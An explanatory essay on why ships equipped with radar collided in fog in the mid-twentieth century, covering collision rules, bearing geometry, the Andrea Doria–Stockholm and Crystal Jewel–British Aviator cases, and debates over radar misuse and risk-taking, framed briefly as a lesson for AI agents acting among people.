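# Why radar made ships collide, and how AI agents can stay predictable among people

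## How ships avoided each other by sight, and what radar showed

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. It began as a way to locate enemy ships and aircraft, and merchant shipping adopted it after the Second World War. By 1950 it was standard equipment on most merchant ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1955). An officer could now detect another ship in thick fog miles before anyone could see or hear it. Yet ships with radar still collided in fog, and some collided only because they had changed course in response to what the radar showed. Seafarers came to speak of radar-assisted collisions. Kemp, in *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, a 1973 doctoral thesis, used the term for collisions between ships that had manoeuvred while in contact only by radar and would have passed clear if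 each had kept its course and speed.

Why this happened still matters, partly because of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions themselves, in software or in a vehicle. They too act among people who expect certain behaviour from whoever they meet, and they may perceive a situation quite differently from those people. Understanding the collisions at sea first requires a little seamanship.

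### Three encounters

Port is the left side of a ship for someone facing the bow (the front), and starboard is the right side. The beam is the direction straight out to either side. Two ships pass port-to-port when each is on the other's left, and starboard-to-starboard when each is on the other's right.

Road traffic has lanes, signs and white lines to sort out who yields. The open sea has none, but every ship has a heading, and an officer can describe where another ship lies by its angle from his own bow. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, or collision regulations, rest on that angle. Governments revised them in 1948, 1960 and 1972 (seafarers call the 1972 version the COLREGs), though the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) judged that the last revision left conduct in the basic encounters substantially as before. The 1948 text, which took effect in 1954 and which the Irish Statute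 Book's *Collision Regulations (Ships and Seaplanes on The Water) Order, 1953* (1953) prints in full, has these rules for ships under engine power when there is a risk of collision:

- Meeting: two ships approach end on, or nearly so. Both turn to starboard and pass port-to-port.
- Crossing: the ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead. The other ship keeps its course and speed.
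- Overtaking: a ship that comes up from more than 22½ degrees behind the other's beam keeps clear until it is well past. If its officer cannot tell whether he is overtaking or crossing, he must assume that he is overtaking.

The meeting rule does not apply to ships that will pass clear if both hold their courses. Two ships on opposite courses, each a safe distance off on the other's starboard side, should carry on.

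In crossing and overtaking, only one ship acts. Seafarers learned the value of this from a rule published in 1840 by Trinity House, the English corporation whose view of good practice carried weight in the courts. The rule made both steamships turn to starboard in every risky encounter. Kemp gives a case in which ships of 10 and 15 knots (nautical miles per hour), due to collide in thirty minutes, both obey the rule and collide in fifteen. In 1860 a Captain Drew told a parliamentary committee that the rule also depended on both officers agreeing that there was danger. If one saw none and held course while the other turned to be safe, the turn itself could cause the collision.

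In most encounters, the rules of 1863 required one ship to give way and the other to hold its course. An international conference in Washington in 1889 required the holding ship to keep its speed as well. Hall, the British delegate who proposed the change, explained that it would reduce uncertainty, so the other ship could pass astern with more confidence. The rules had become a convention in the strict sense, a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. Holding course and speed helps only because it makes the ship predictable. When the ships are so close that the other can no longer avoid a collision alone, the holding ship must act too.

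### The steady bearing

Officers first had to judge whether there was a risk of collision, and they had a simple test. They watched the other ship's bearing, which is the compass direction in which it lies. If the bearing stayed the same while the distance fell, the ships were on course to collide.

Suppose two ships at constant speeds will reach the same point at the same moment. The ships and that point form a triangle. When half the remaining time has passed, each ship is half as far from the point, so the triangle's sides are half as long but its shape is the same, and the line from one ship to the other still points the same way.

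The same idea covers a near miss. An officer can treat his own ship as standing still and the other as doing all the moving. If neither ship changes course or speed, the other moves along a straight line relative to his. The shortest distance from his ship to that line is how close the two will come, called the closest point of approach. If the other ship is at range R, and its line of relative motion makes an angle θ with the line of sight, the closest point of approach is R × sin θ. On a collision course θ is zero and the bearing never changes; otherwise it drifts, slowly at first and then fast.

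A ship on exactly the opposite course, one nautical mile to the right of one's own track, lies about 6 degrees to the right of the bow when it is ten miles ahead. The angle grows to about 11 degrees at five miles, 27 at two miles, and 90 as the ship goes by. If both ships make 15 knots, the gap closes at half a mile a minute, so the change from 6 degrees to 11 takes ten minutes. An officer who sees this change and understands that the ships will pass clear of each other keeps his course.

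### What the lights gave both ships

By day, an experienced sailor can tell another ship's heading from its hull and masts. At night, he relies on its lights. Under the 1948 rules, a ship under way shows a green light on its starboard side and a red one on its port side, each visible from right ahead to 22½ degrees behind the beam. A white stern light covers the remaining 135 degrees. An observer can therefore tell from the colour he sees which sector around the other ship he is in.

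The lights' sectors match the steering rules. An officer who sees only another ship's stern light is overtaking it. If he sees both red and green straight ahead, the ships are meeting end on. In a crossing, the officer with the other ship to starboard sees its red light, and the officer on that ship sees a green light to port. Thomas Gray, an official at Britain's Board of Trade, put the rules into verses that sold or circulated in the hundreds of thousands: "If to your starboard Red appear, / It is your duty to keep clear".

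Larger ships also carry two white masthead lights, the forward one lower than the after one. From dead ahead, one appears directly above the other. As soon as the ship swings, they move apart, and the lower light moves to the side the bow is turning towards. American ships used the second light before the 1889 conference accepted it as an option, and the 1948 rules made it compulsory for most ships of 150 feet or more.

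An officer could see which way the other ship was heading, and could see it turn almost as it happened. He could also work out what the other officer saw. If he saw a red light to starboard, he knew that the other officer saw his green light to port and would expect him to give way. This is shared perception, in which the parties perceive the same situation and can tell that the others perceive it too. Whistle signals backed this up, since a ship in sight of another had to announce a turn with one short blast for starboard or two for port.

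Sight was less reliable when two ships approached nearly end on, because each officer had to judge how his own ship looked from the other bridge, and the two could judge differently. Philip Colomb, a naval captain and critic of the rules, complained in 1885 that the meeting rule required two men who could not speak to each other to agree that they were end on and that there was a risk. Still, when one ship turned, the officer on the other could generally see it within seconds.

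### What the radar showed

A marine radar of the late 1940s had a turning aerial and a round screen with one's own ship at the centre. Other ships appeared as spots of light at the right distance and direction from it. In *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road*, Taussig (1949), an American naval officer, warned others who stood watch that "Radar is not television". A spot did not show which end of a ship was the bow, and a lighthouse could look just like a ship.

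The beam was also broad. Taussig put the resolution of an average set at 4 to 5 degrees, which at five miles is a strip 700 to 900 yards wide. Two ships inside that strip would appear as one. At close range, echoes from the waves could hide everything. He thought even a good set could not measure a ship's bearing to within a degree or two.

One look at the radar screen gave only a distance and a bearing, while one look by eye might also give course and speed. To get those from radar, an officer had to mark the spot's position, wait, and mark it again, preferably several more times. The line through the marks showed the other ship's motion relative to his own, and he extended it past the centre of the screen to find the closest point of approach. To find the other ship's true course and speed, he then drew a triangle that added his own ship's movement back in.

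When bearings are taken close together, errors of one degree can make a plot show a ship passing on the wrong side. The ship in the earlier example will pass one mile to starboard. An officer takes one bearing when it is ten miles ahead and another three minutes later, by which time the true angle has grown from about 5.7 degrees to 6.7. If he reads the first a degree too high and the second a degree too low, his plot shows the ship crossing his bow and passing about a mile to port. With the same two errors ten minutes apart, the plot shows it passing a little over half a mile to starboard, which is the correct side.

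Now suppose that the other ship, five miles away, turns about 23 degrees to its own starboard, towards the observer's track. This changes a safe passing into a collision about ten minutes later. In clear weather the officer would see its masthead lights change sides at once, and within range of its sidelights he would see red instead of green. On radar the only sign is that the bearing stops drifting. It stays at 11 degrees, whereas without the turn it would have reached 14 after two minutes and 16 after three. Given the accuracy of the set, he needs perhaps three minutes to be sure something has changed, and by then the ships are a mile and a half closer. Meanwhile, his plot joins marks from before and after the turn, so it shows a course the other ship never steered.

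Something similar happened to the American naval ship *Corduba* off Virginia in 1948. In fog, its radar showed a ship almost dead ahead at 8,800 yards. Eight minutes later the bearing was the same and the range was 4,000 yards, the clearest warning the steady-bearing test can give. The *Corduba* turned 20 degrees to starboard and slowed from 11 knots to 4. At about the same time the other ship, the *Joyce Kilmer*, turned to port to look for an anchorage. Nobody on the *Corduba* knew about the turn, and eight minutes later the *Kilmer* came out of the fog and struck it. Taussig faulted the *Corduba* for not continuing to take bearings but thought this partly excusable, because other ships needed watching, every blast of the steam whistle blurred the radar screen, and the radar was of little use inside about 1,500 yards.

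An officer's own turns could also mislead him, since he often judged another ship's position from his own bow. In 1951 a tanker in the Gulf of Mexico collided with a ship that had looked on radar as if it were drawing safely clear. The tanker's master saw its echo about 22 degrees to starboard at six miles, and ten minutes later about 45 degrees to starboard at three miles. But he had turned 14 degrees to port in between, which accounted for well over half the change. The Coast Guard's analysis was that he may well have thought the other ship's bearing had really changed by the full amount.

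Plotting was also slow. American officers generally did it on paper in the chartroom, with parallel rules and dividers, until 1955, when the Navy released a plastic plotting board that could sit at the radar. In Britain, Tyrrell proposed in *Radar and Collision at Sea* a strip of tracing material that would roll across the screen at a rate matching the ship's speed. Automatic plotting came much later. The officer at the radar often ran the whole bridge as well. Wylie, in *Radar as an Anti-Collision Aid*, described one who was also watchkeeper and navigator, with perhaps six or eight ships to follow.

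### Rules for ships in sight

The collision regulations gave an officer almost no guidance on what to do with a radar plot. The 1948 text attached the words "in sight of one another" only to the whistle signals, but most writers held that the steering rules also applied only to ships in sight of one another. Wylie, who worked for the British shipowners' Radio Advisory Service, reasoned that an officer can safely hold his course only if he can count on the other ship to give way, and that a radar echo gives him no such assurance. The 1960 revision, reproduced in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1966), added the condition to the steering rules.

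Ships in fog had only fog signals and a duty of caution. A ship under power and moving had to sound one long blast at least every two minutes. It had to go at a "moderate speed", which nobody had defined in knots. When it heard a fog signal ahead of its beam from a ship whose position was unknown, it had to stop its engines if circumstances allowed and then proceed carefully. None of these rules covered which way to turn. Officers could not announce a turn either, because seafarers generally agreed that the whistle signals for turning were wrong between ships out of sight of each other, according to *Radar Usage and Speed in Fog*, a letter from the early 1950s.

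Clissold's 1954 letter *Radar and Collision at Sea* gives an example of this. Ship A finds ship B on its radar, eight or nine miles off to starboard, and the plot shows that they will pass dangerously close. In clear weather, A would keep out of the way and B would keep its course and speed. In fog, neither ship has these duties. The officer on B may not want to wait until the ships are close, and could slow down or turn to port to pass behind A. But A may be about to turn to starboard to pass behind B, and B's officer cannot even tell whether anyone on A is using radar.

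## What the investigations of radar collisions found

Officers in real ships had already faced the uncertainty that Clissold described, and some had collided. By Kemp's definition, a collision is radar-assisted if the officers manoeuvred on radar alone and the ships would otherwise have passed clear. Investigators can often establish the first condition from logs and witnesses. To establish the second, they need the ships' positions, courses and speeds from before anyone acted, so that they can work out where the ships would have gone if neither had manoeuvred.

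The definition leaves out many accidents to ships with radar. Officers already on a collision course may notice the danger too late, or turn and still fail to get clear. Radar did not create the danger in these cases. In a radar-assisted collision, the ships were safe until someone took an action that was meant to make them safer but put them in danger.

### The early cases

In 1949, Taussig estimated that there had been about twenty collisions, and he described about half of them. Few fit Kemp's definition. Nobody on the Army transport *Barry* was using its radar when it ran into a wooden fishing vessel. Off Long Beach in 1947, the *Andromeda* hit a wooden barge so low in the water that the radar operator did not find it in time, although the bridge had asked him to look. In New York's Ambrose Channel, officers on the *Nespelen* followed the French ship *Indochinois* on radar from 7,600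 yards, but the channel is only about 650 yards wide and they had no room to get out of its way.

The *Corduba* and the *Joyce Kilmer* do not quite fit either, because the steady bearing shows they were already heading for a collision or a very near miss. The radar correctly warned the *Corduba*'s officers, but the *Kilmer*'s turn undid their response.

Two collisions that Taussig took from the Coast Guard's *Proceedings* come closer to being collisions that radar caused. Both ships had radar in each case, and the reports mentioned no fault in the equipment. The ships met head on, and one turned to port while the other turned to starboard, which took them toward the same side, like two people in a corridor who step the same way. Taussig does not say whether the ships would have passed clear if neither had turned, so even these cases are uncertain. He used them to ask how an officer on watch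 should manoeuvre without knowing what the other ship will do or whether it has radar. He advised officers to assume that it had none, to act early and, other things being equal, to turn to starboard.

### The *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm*

The most famous radar-assisted collision happened south of Nantucket Island on the night of 25 July 1956. The Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was heading to New York with 1,706 people aboard, and the *Stockholm*, a Swedish liner of less than half its tonnage, was leaving New York. No other ships were nearby, and officers on each liner had the other on radar for at least 18 minutes before the collision. Fifty-one people died, and the *Andrea Doria* sank the next morning.

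Both ships carried course recorders, which traced their headings on moving strips of paper. Researchers including Samuel Halpern later combined these traces with the ships' speeds to reconstruct their tracks. In *El capitán que murió de pena* ("The captain who died of grief"), Jar Torre (2012), a merchant officer before he joined the Spanish Navy, presents these reconstructions alongside the officers' testimony.

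Captain Piero Calamai had been on the *Andrea Doria*'s bridge since mid-afternoon, expecting fog. He had shut the watertight doors, started the fog signal and cut the speed from 23 knots to 21.8. Two officers were on watch with him. At 10.20 p.m. they passed a mile from the Nantucket lightship without seeing its light, and steered 268 degrees, almost due west.

The *Stockholm* was heading almost due east at 18.5 knots in moonlight and had not yet reached the fog. Its captain went to his cabin at about ten and left the bridge to the third officer, Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen, who was 26. Three seamen took turns at the wheel and on lookout. Carstens, as his shipmates called him, had orders to call the captain if there was fog and to pass no ship at less than a mile.

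At 10.45 the Italian officers picked up an echo 17 miles ahead. They testified that it lay 4 degrees to starboard, but the reconstruction puts it at 1 degree. None of them plotted it, and according to Jar Torre hardly anybody did at the time. They judged by eye that the ship would pass about a mile off on their starboard side. According to PBS's *Andrea Doria*, an extract from the book *Lost Liners*, Calamai began to think it was a small coastal vessel that would soon turn north for Nantucket. That turn would have taken it further out of his way.

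At 10.53 Carstens picked up the *Andrea Doria* 12 miles off, 1 degree to port, and plotted it. He testified that he marked it at ten miles, 2 degrees to port, and again at six miles, 4 degrees to port. A line through those two positions has it passing a little over half a mile to port of the *Stockholm*, which matches the distance he gave but is less than the mile his captain required. He meant to widen the gap by turning to starboard, but he waited until he could see the other ship's lights.

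At 11.05, with four miles between the ships, Calamai ordered a turn of 4 degrees to port to leave more room for a starboard-to-starboard passing. He had open ocean to his left. To pass port-to-port, he would have had to cross the other ship's bow and move towards busier coastal waters. Carstens still saw no lights. The moon was up, and he does not seem to have considered that a fog bank might lie ahead.

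At 11.09, at a range of about a mile and a half, Carstens turned to starboard, by about 20 degrees by his own account and 26 according to the course recorder. He gave no whistle signal. Then he went to answer the telephone. The lookout was calling to report lights 20 degrees to port.

The officers on the *Andrea Doria* had been wondering why a ship so close made no fog signal. Then its lights came out of the fog to starboard. Calamai saw the lower masthead light move across under the higher one and the red sidelight appear, which meant that the ship was turning towards him. He ordered full left rudder and two short blasts, and kept his engines at full ahead, hoping to turn away faster than the other ship was turning in. Carstens came back from the telephone to find a green light where he expected a red one, and the liner crossing his bow. He ordered hard to starboard and full astern. At 11.11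 the *Stockholm*'s bow, strengthened for ice, went into the *Andrea Doria*'s starboard side just behind the bridge.

### What the two sides disputed

Both companies went to court in New York, where they gave conflicting accounts of the collision, according to a summary in Time magazine that year. The Swedish American Line said that visibility was good and that the ships were passing safely port-to-port, each showing the other its red light, until the *Andrea Doria* veered left across the *Stockholm*'s bow. The Italian Line said that the night was dark and foggy and that the ships were passing clear starboard-to-starboard until the *Stockholm* turned right.

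Each side may have been right about the fog around its own ship. The *Andrea Doria* had been in fog for hours, and the *Stockholm* was about to enter it. It is less clear how far away the other ship's lights were when the officers first saw them. The Italians said 1.1 miles, and Carstens said nearly two.

The reconstruction favours the Italian account of which side the ships were passing on, but it also explains how Carstens came to believe the opposite. The *Stockholm* was heading 091 degrees and the *Andrea Doria* 268, which is 3 degrees away from exactly opposite. So at twelve miles the *Andrea Doria* was slightly to port of the *Stockholm*'s bow, while the *Stockholm* was slightly to starboard of the *Andrea Doria*'s. By 11.05 the *Andrea Doria* was dead ahead of the *Stockholm*, and by 11.09, after Calamai's small turn, it was about 5 degrees to starboard.

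Carstens did not notice the drift. His radar always showed his own ship's bow at the top of the screen, so whenever the bow swung one way, every echo swung the other. The seaman who had taken the wheel at 10.40 was letting the bow swing 2 or 3 degrees to either side. At six miles, 3 degrees amounts to about 0.3 miles sideways. According to the estimates Jar Torre gives, the ships would have passed only 0.10 to 0.25 miles apart if neither had turned, so a 0.3-mile error was enough to show the other ship on the wrong side.

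People who used these sets disagree about how likely such an error was. Halpern quotes the captain of the *Île de France*, a French liner that came to the rescue, as saying that radar readings in the 1950s were uncertain by 4 to 5 degrees. A former navigator who writes on a ship-history forum as Jim C. rejects that. He took his radar course in 1956, often checked his readings against objects he could see, and never found such an error. In his experience, the helmsman called out when the ship was exactly on course, and the officer took the bearing then. Jar Torre agrees that officers asked the helmsman for the heading, but thinks errors still occurred when a ship would not hold steady. A course recorder cannot show whether Carstens got a steady heading for his two marks.

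Accounts also differ on whether Carstens turned before or after he saw the lights. He testified that he saw them first. According to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, most people now accept the analysis in Captain Richard Cahill's book *Collisions and Their Causes*, which concludes that Carstens turned before he saw them. Jar Torre agrees, and the angles support this view. A ship 5 degrees to starboard of the bow lies 21 degrees to port of it after a turn of 26 degrees to starboard. On this account, the lights appeared to port, where Carstens expected them, because he had already turned.

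In work published from 1959 on, the naval engineer John Carrothers proposed that Carstens had made a different mistake: his radar was set to a range of five miles, and he read it as fifteen. Every distance would then have been a third of what Carstens believed. His marks at "ten" and "six" miles would have been at about 3.3 and 2 miles, five and three minutes before the collision instead of fifteen and nine. PBS's *The Crash of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm* presents this as the only explanation that fits the testimony, but the swinging helm also explains the error about the side, and Jar Torre considers Carrothers's idea unlikely. The times of the two marks would settle the question, but Carstens had wiped his plot clean.

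No authority ever published a finding of cause. The collision happened in international waters, so the U.S. Coast Guard wrote no report. An Italian inquiry blamed the Swedes, but its results stayed secret. The U.S. Congress ordered an investigation into why the *Andrea Doria* had heeled over and sunk, not why the ships had collided. The lawsuits ended after four months of hearings, before any trial. Maritime law let shipowners limit their liability if they had not been negligent themselves. A trial could have removed that limit and exposed the companies to claims of about 117 million dollars. The same insurers covered both companies, which settled in January 1957. They set up a fund of 5.7 million dollars for the victims, and each paid for its own damage.

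Before researchers had finished studying the course recorders, the public came to blame the Italians, partly because of Alvin Moscow's bestselling book *Collision Course*, which blamed the *Andrea Doria*. Jar Torre would have given the Italians two fifths of the blame.

Kemp treated this as the culmination of a series of radar-assisted collisions. If the reconstruction is right, it fits his definition only loosely, because the ships would have passed about 200 to 450 metres apart and the *Andrea Doria* was 213 metres long.

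### A case that went to judgment

The collision of the *Crystal Jewel* and the *British Aviator* fits the definition better, and three tribunals examined it. Vosper and Batchelor (2022) describe it in *A Radar Assisted Collision at Sea*, written for the National Maritime Museum Cornwall. The *Crystal Jewel* was a British cargo ship carrying grain to Rotterdam, and the *British Aviator* was a much larger BP tanker bound for the Persian Gulf. They collided in the English Channel on the morning of 23 September 1961, in fog that limited visibility to 300 to 400 feet.

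Both ships were running at half speed and sounding their fog signals at the proper intervals. Officers on each picked up the other on radar at about ten miles, half an hour before the ships would meet. The echoes showed that the ships would pass clear, starboard-to-starboard. Then, relying on faulty radar observations, the officers of both ships made a series of manoeuvres that caused the ships to collide at 8.51. The tanker's bow went twenty feet into the *Crystal Jewel*'s bridge and living quarters, breaking the captain's legs and killing his 14-year-old daughter.

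A formal investigation in February 1962 found both ships to blame and suspended both masters for twelve months. The owners then went to the Admiralty Court over the damage, and in 1964 the judge gave the *British Aviator* three fifths of the blame and the *Crystal Jewel* two fifths. The *British Aviator*'s owners appealed, asking only for equal shares, and the Court of Appeal agreed in March 1965. The change saved them £60,000, a tenth of the total, so the combined damage must have been about £600,000.

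The appeal judges were sure that the collision would never have happened without misuse of radar. The evidence that the ships had been going to pass clear is also stronger than in the case of the *Andrea Doria*, because the officers of both ships had tracked each other for half an hour and a court accepted that conclusion. The courts disagreed on how to divide the blame, although they had the same facts.

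### How two avoiding turns can cause a collision

Two ships can be on course to pass safely, take action to be safer, and collide. Suppose one ship is steering due north and another due south, each at 20 knots. The southbound ship is 5 miles ahead of the northbound one and 1 mile to the right of its track. If both hold their course and speed, they pass starboard-to-starboard, 1 mile apart, after seven and a half minutes.

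The distance at the closest point of approach is R × sin θ, where the range R is 5.1 miles and the angle θ is 11.3 degrees in this encounter. When two ships have equal speed, a turn by either one swings the line of relative motion by half the angle of the turn, because that line lies midway between the southbound ship's heading and the reverse of the northbound ship's heading. Here, θ increases if the northbound ship turns to port and decreases if the southbound ship turns to starboard. A large enough starboard turn by the southbound ship takes θ past zero, and the ships then pass port-to-port.

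Suppose that the northbound officer thinks as Calamai did. He sees a ship to starboard and turns 5 degrees to port to give it more room. The southbound officer thinks as Carstens did, or simply prefers the usual port-to-port passing, and turns 28 degrees to starboard. If both turn at once, and the turns take no time, the results are these:

| Northbound ship | Southbound ship | θ | Closest point of approach | Passing |
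|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 11.3° | 1.0 mile | Starboard-to-starboard |
| 5° to port | Holds course | 13.8° | 1.2 miles | Starboard-to-starboard |
| Holds course | 28° to starboard | 2.7° | 0.24 miles | Port-to-port |
| 5° to port | 28° to starboard | 0.2° | About 30 metres | Collision |
| 5° to port | 45° to starboard | 8.7° | 0.77 miles | Port-to-port |

The 30 metres is the distance between the ships' centres. Their courses now cross at an angle, so two hulls 200 metres long would collide.

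Turns like these are cancelling manoeuvres, two avoiding actions that are each safe alone but together put the ships back on a collision course. The northbound ship's turn alone would add room, and the southbound ship's alone would leave a gap of about 440 metres, which is uncomfortable but clear. The southbound ship has to turn more than 22.6 degrees to cross the northbound ship's track, because a turn of exactly 22.6 degrees brings θ to zero. Its officer has chosen 28 degrees, leaving a margin of about 5 degrees, which the northbound ship's 5-degree turn uses up.

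The result depends on the difference between the two turns. If the northbound ship had also turned by 28 degrees, the ships would have passed starboard-to-starboard at 1 mile, as if neither had turned. If the southbound ship had turned by 45 degrees, as in the last row, the northbound ship's small turn to port would have reduced the room between them but done no harm. Neither officer can choose well without knowing what the other is doing. If the northbound ship turns first and the southbound officer waits three minutes to check on it, the 5-degree turn will have changed its bearing by only about a degree and a half from what he would otherwise have seen. Taussig doubted that even a good radar set could measure a bearing that finely.

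The direction of a turn matters as much as its size. Kemp uses the same kind of construction for two ships on crossing collision courses, one at 10 knots and the other at 12½. The ships pass 2.1 miles apart if the slower one turns to port, but 0.3 miles apart if it turns to starboard through the same angle.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Investigators do this arithmetic in reverse. They know both ships were in the same place at the moment of collision. If they also know each ship's headings and speeds for the minutes before, they can trace both tracks back to where the ships were when each officer made his choice. They can also work from the radar readings. The range between the *Corduba* and the *Kilmer* fell by 4,800 yards in eight minutes, a closing speed of about 18 knots. The *Corduba* was making 11, so the *Kilmer* must have been making about 7. Taussig reports that the Navy's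 radar showed this speed, and that it was too fast for the fog.

Small errors grow as investigators run the tracks backwards. At 18.5 knots the *Stockholm* covered about five and a half miles between picking up the *Andrea Doria* and hitting it. A constant one-degree error in its recorder would shift its calculated starting position sideways by about 0.1 miles, as much as the lowest estimate of the distance at which the ships would have passed. Jar Torre notes that the *Stockholm*'s recorder was 2.5 degrees out, that someone had offset the *Andrea Doria*'s by 11 degrees the day before, and that its clock was only roughly right. Investigators can correct for offsets they know about, but he and Halpern still read the *Andrea Doria*'s trace differently for the minutes after the impact. These uncertainties are why the analysts give different figures for how close the ships would have passed,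 though they agree it would have been very close.

Without good records, an investigator has far less to go on. In April 1942 the American destroyer *Wilkes* collided with the British ship *Davila* in Massachusetts Bay. The destroyer's captain remembered two radar reports of an object on the same bearing, at 3,500 yards and later at 2,300, but nobody had noted the times. The ships were closing at about 36 knots if the reports were one minute apart, but at about 12 if they were three minutes apart. Taussig plotted the possibilities, allowed for the crude early radar, and found that the object's course could have been anywhere within a 180-degree range. The radar operator had written his log the next day without having seen a clock during his watch, and he had entered echoes for a time when none were visible on the screen.

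Witnesses also have reasons to distort their accounts. Belhag Ahmed (1988), in *Investigation into end-on collisions at sea*, a dissertation at the World Maritime University in Sweden, points out that officers tend to protect themselves and their ships' owners, sometimes by hiding facts or destroying evidence. Even honest officers forget, because inquiries take so long. The two ships' crews often give different times, bearings and distances for the same encounter, so he warned that his own diagrams of ten collisions were not exact.

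He also found it hard to get reports. Some governments held no investigations. Others looked into only one ship's side or kept the results confidential, and some did not want to put their own ships at a disadvantage. More than nine in ten civil cases were settled out of court, as the *Andrea Doria* case was, and so produced no judgment. The collisions that people can study in detail are therefore a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

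A court also has to decide who broke which rule and who pays, which is a narrower question than why the ships collided. Kemp observes that the Admiralty Courts held excessive speed at least partly responsible for nearly every fog collision. Since the fog rules did not cover turns, a court that wanted to blame an officer had little else to hold against him. The verdicts are good evidence that ships were going fast, but much weaker evidence that speed, rather than a turn, caused a particular collision.

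The inquiries also do not show how often radar prevented a collision, because courts investigated only collisions that happened. Taussig knew of many unreported cases in which officers had helped by passing on radar information, and he described one that the *New York Herald Tribune* had reported in December 1945. In fog on the Great Lakes, the mate of a merchant ship with radar was watching two echoes and became convinced that they were on collision courses with each other. He radioed both ships, and they manoeuvred clear.

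## The view that navigators misused radar and took larger risks

When governments met in London in 1960 to revise the collision regulations, the British delegation wanted to leave the main rule for fog unchanged. According to Kemp, the delegates said British authorities had investigated collisions involving ships with radar, and every one had come from "flagrant breach of the existing rules". The delegates thought the rules were short, clear and good enough to prevent collisions if officers obeyed them strictly. They wanted better training instead of a new rule, but the conference changed the rule.

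The claim is more plausible than the story of the *Andrea Doria* may suggest. Suppose two ships in fog are each going slowly enough to stop within half the distance at which they will sight each other. Even if their officers misread the radar and turn the wrong way, the ships can still stop in time once they see each other. On this view, a wrong turn brings ships together, but they collide only because they are going too fast.

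### What officers did wrong with radar

Some of the mistakes were basic, such as setting the radar to too short a range. In 1962 Captain Bini of the Italian Navy, commenting on Wylie's *Mathematics and the Collision Regulations*, mentioned a collision in which one ship had its radar on the one-mile scale. If two ships approach head on at 20 knots each, they will collide ninety seconds after an echo first appears at one mile. In *Legal Aspects of Radar and Collision—II*, Wylie similarly blamed a poor look-out and too short a range scale for the collision between the *Nassau* and the *Brott*, which happened while one was overtaking the other and a third ship was also a threat.

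Other mistakes came from a lack of skill. In a letter on *Radar Usage and Speed in Fog*, Wylie imagined a lawyer in the Admiralty Court asking an officer after a collision whether the radar was working and how well, whether he had experience of plotting and of acting on radar information, and whether he had been plotting this particular ship. He argued that the answers would vary enormously from one bridge to the next. Bini had served in warships that plotted other ships continuously, and he saw from the plots that most merchant ships acted late, as if a change of course were "a most uncommon event". He wanted officers to make better use of the tools they had, and to study the geometry of collisions as part of their training.

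Radar training did improve. In 1954, Tyrrell proposed that lecturers teach plotting on mock radar screens. *Investigation into marine collisions* (Saleh, 1985), a World Maritime University dissertation, describes a later study that used a simple radar simulator. The study suggested that radar had not met expectations because of weaknesses in mariners' training, knowledge, attitude or experience. As a result, officers had to earn a radar observer's certificate before they could qualify as second mate.

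Misuse also included neglect. In *Collision Avoidance at Sea in the Mid-20th Century*, Kemp, Bechley and colleagues (2012) recall that shipmasters often thought radar distracted the officer on watch from his proper duties. An officer under such a master probably would not have become good at plotting. But those masters do not fit the idea that radar made seamen overconfident, so misuse and risk-taking need separate evidence.

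### Moderate speed and the courts

The regulations required a "moderate speed" in fog, and radar made the phrase harder to apply. In *Radar and the Rule of the Road at Sea*, Wylie (1950) wanted to settle principles before a long series of accidents led the courts to do so. He concluded that radar might justify a more liberal reading of "moderate". The Royal Navy's regulations soon accepted radar as one of the circumstances that could affect a ship's speed.

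In the paper *Radar Usage and Speed in Fog*, a Captain Robb went further and tried to define moderate speed with a formula, based on how far away the radar could detect other ships in those waters and how quickly the ship could stop. Wylie answered with a counterexample in his first letter on the paper. Two ships approach head on in mid-Atlantic at 20 knots. Each needs a mile and a half, and seven and a half minutes, to stop. Ship A has radar and finds B at six miles. B has no radar and is upwind, so its officers do not hear A's fog signal.

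A's officer watches the echo for three minutes, while the range falls to four miles, and then begins to stop his ship. Ten and a half minutes after the first contact, A has covered two and a half miles and B three and a half, which is all of the six miles between them. A has stopped in good time by the formula, but B has reached it.

The example led Wylie to his most repeated advice, to turn early and boldly. He thought Robb's article would focus attention on speed and stopping, when the officer should have changed course long before to remove the risk. He also feared that the less intelligent would push any formula to its limit and forget whatever it left out.

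He made the same complaint about the courts' habit of blaming speed, and thought that in some cases the fundamental cause was an unwise turn that the rules allowed. Kemp considered this a little unfair to the judges, who had to apply the law as it stood. The judges also took some notice of turns. In Lloyd's Law Reports, the headings for *The "Prins Alexander"* (1953), on a radar collision in fog, include a change of course before sighting as well as excessive speeds. The headings for *The "British Aviator"* (1965), on the collision with the *Crystal Jewel*, include misuse of radar, a change of course, excessive speed and a bad look-out.

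The British delegation's figure of "every one" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that speed caused the collisions. Investigators looked only at ships that had collided. If most ships in fog were going faster than a court would have allowed, investigators would have found the same breach in most ships that arrived safely. To show that speed made the difference, they needed to show that the ships that collided were going faster than the others.

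Strict obedience was also difficult. Officers on the *Crystal Jewel* and the *British Aviator* could see 300 to 400 feet. To stop within half that distance, each ship would have had to stop in less than its own length, so it could barely have moved. The 1972 revision replaced "moderate speed" with "safe speed", but Kemp objected that nobody could know whether a speed was safe until the ship was out of the fog, because any collision would mean the speed had been unsafe.

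### Did radar make officers bolder?

Radar may also have changed how much risk officers were willing to take. Phillips (1975) argued in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea* that it let mariners take greater risks, and that "the risks which are in fact taken are greater than the equipment allows". People now call this risk compensation. When a safety device makes people feel safer, they take more risk, which offsets part of the benefit or even outweighs it. An officer who can see only half a mile slows down, but with radar he can detect a ship at ten miles and keeps his speed, even though the echo does not show him which way the ship is heading.

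Officers also had reasons to hurry. Saleh lists possible reasons why radar had not clearly reduced collisions. One is that ships with radar tended to go faster in poor visibility. Another is that technical improvements, along with pressure to keep to schedules, made risk more tempting. Wylie's second letter describes seamen as "anxious to hurry along on their ways". Another correspondent, Ronald Bolton, pointed out on the same page that a seaman who narrowly avoids a collision never appears in court, however badly he has behaved. Bolton had once missed a ship in broad daylight "by the thickness of a visiting card" and heard no more about it. An officer who went too fast in fog a hundred times without a collision would have come to think it was safe.

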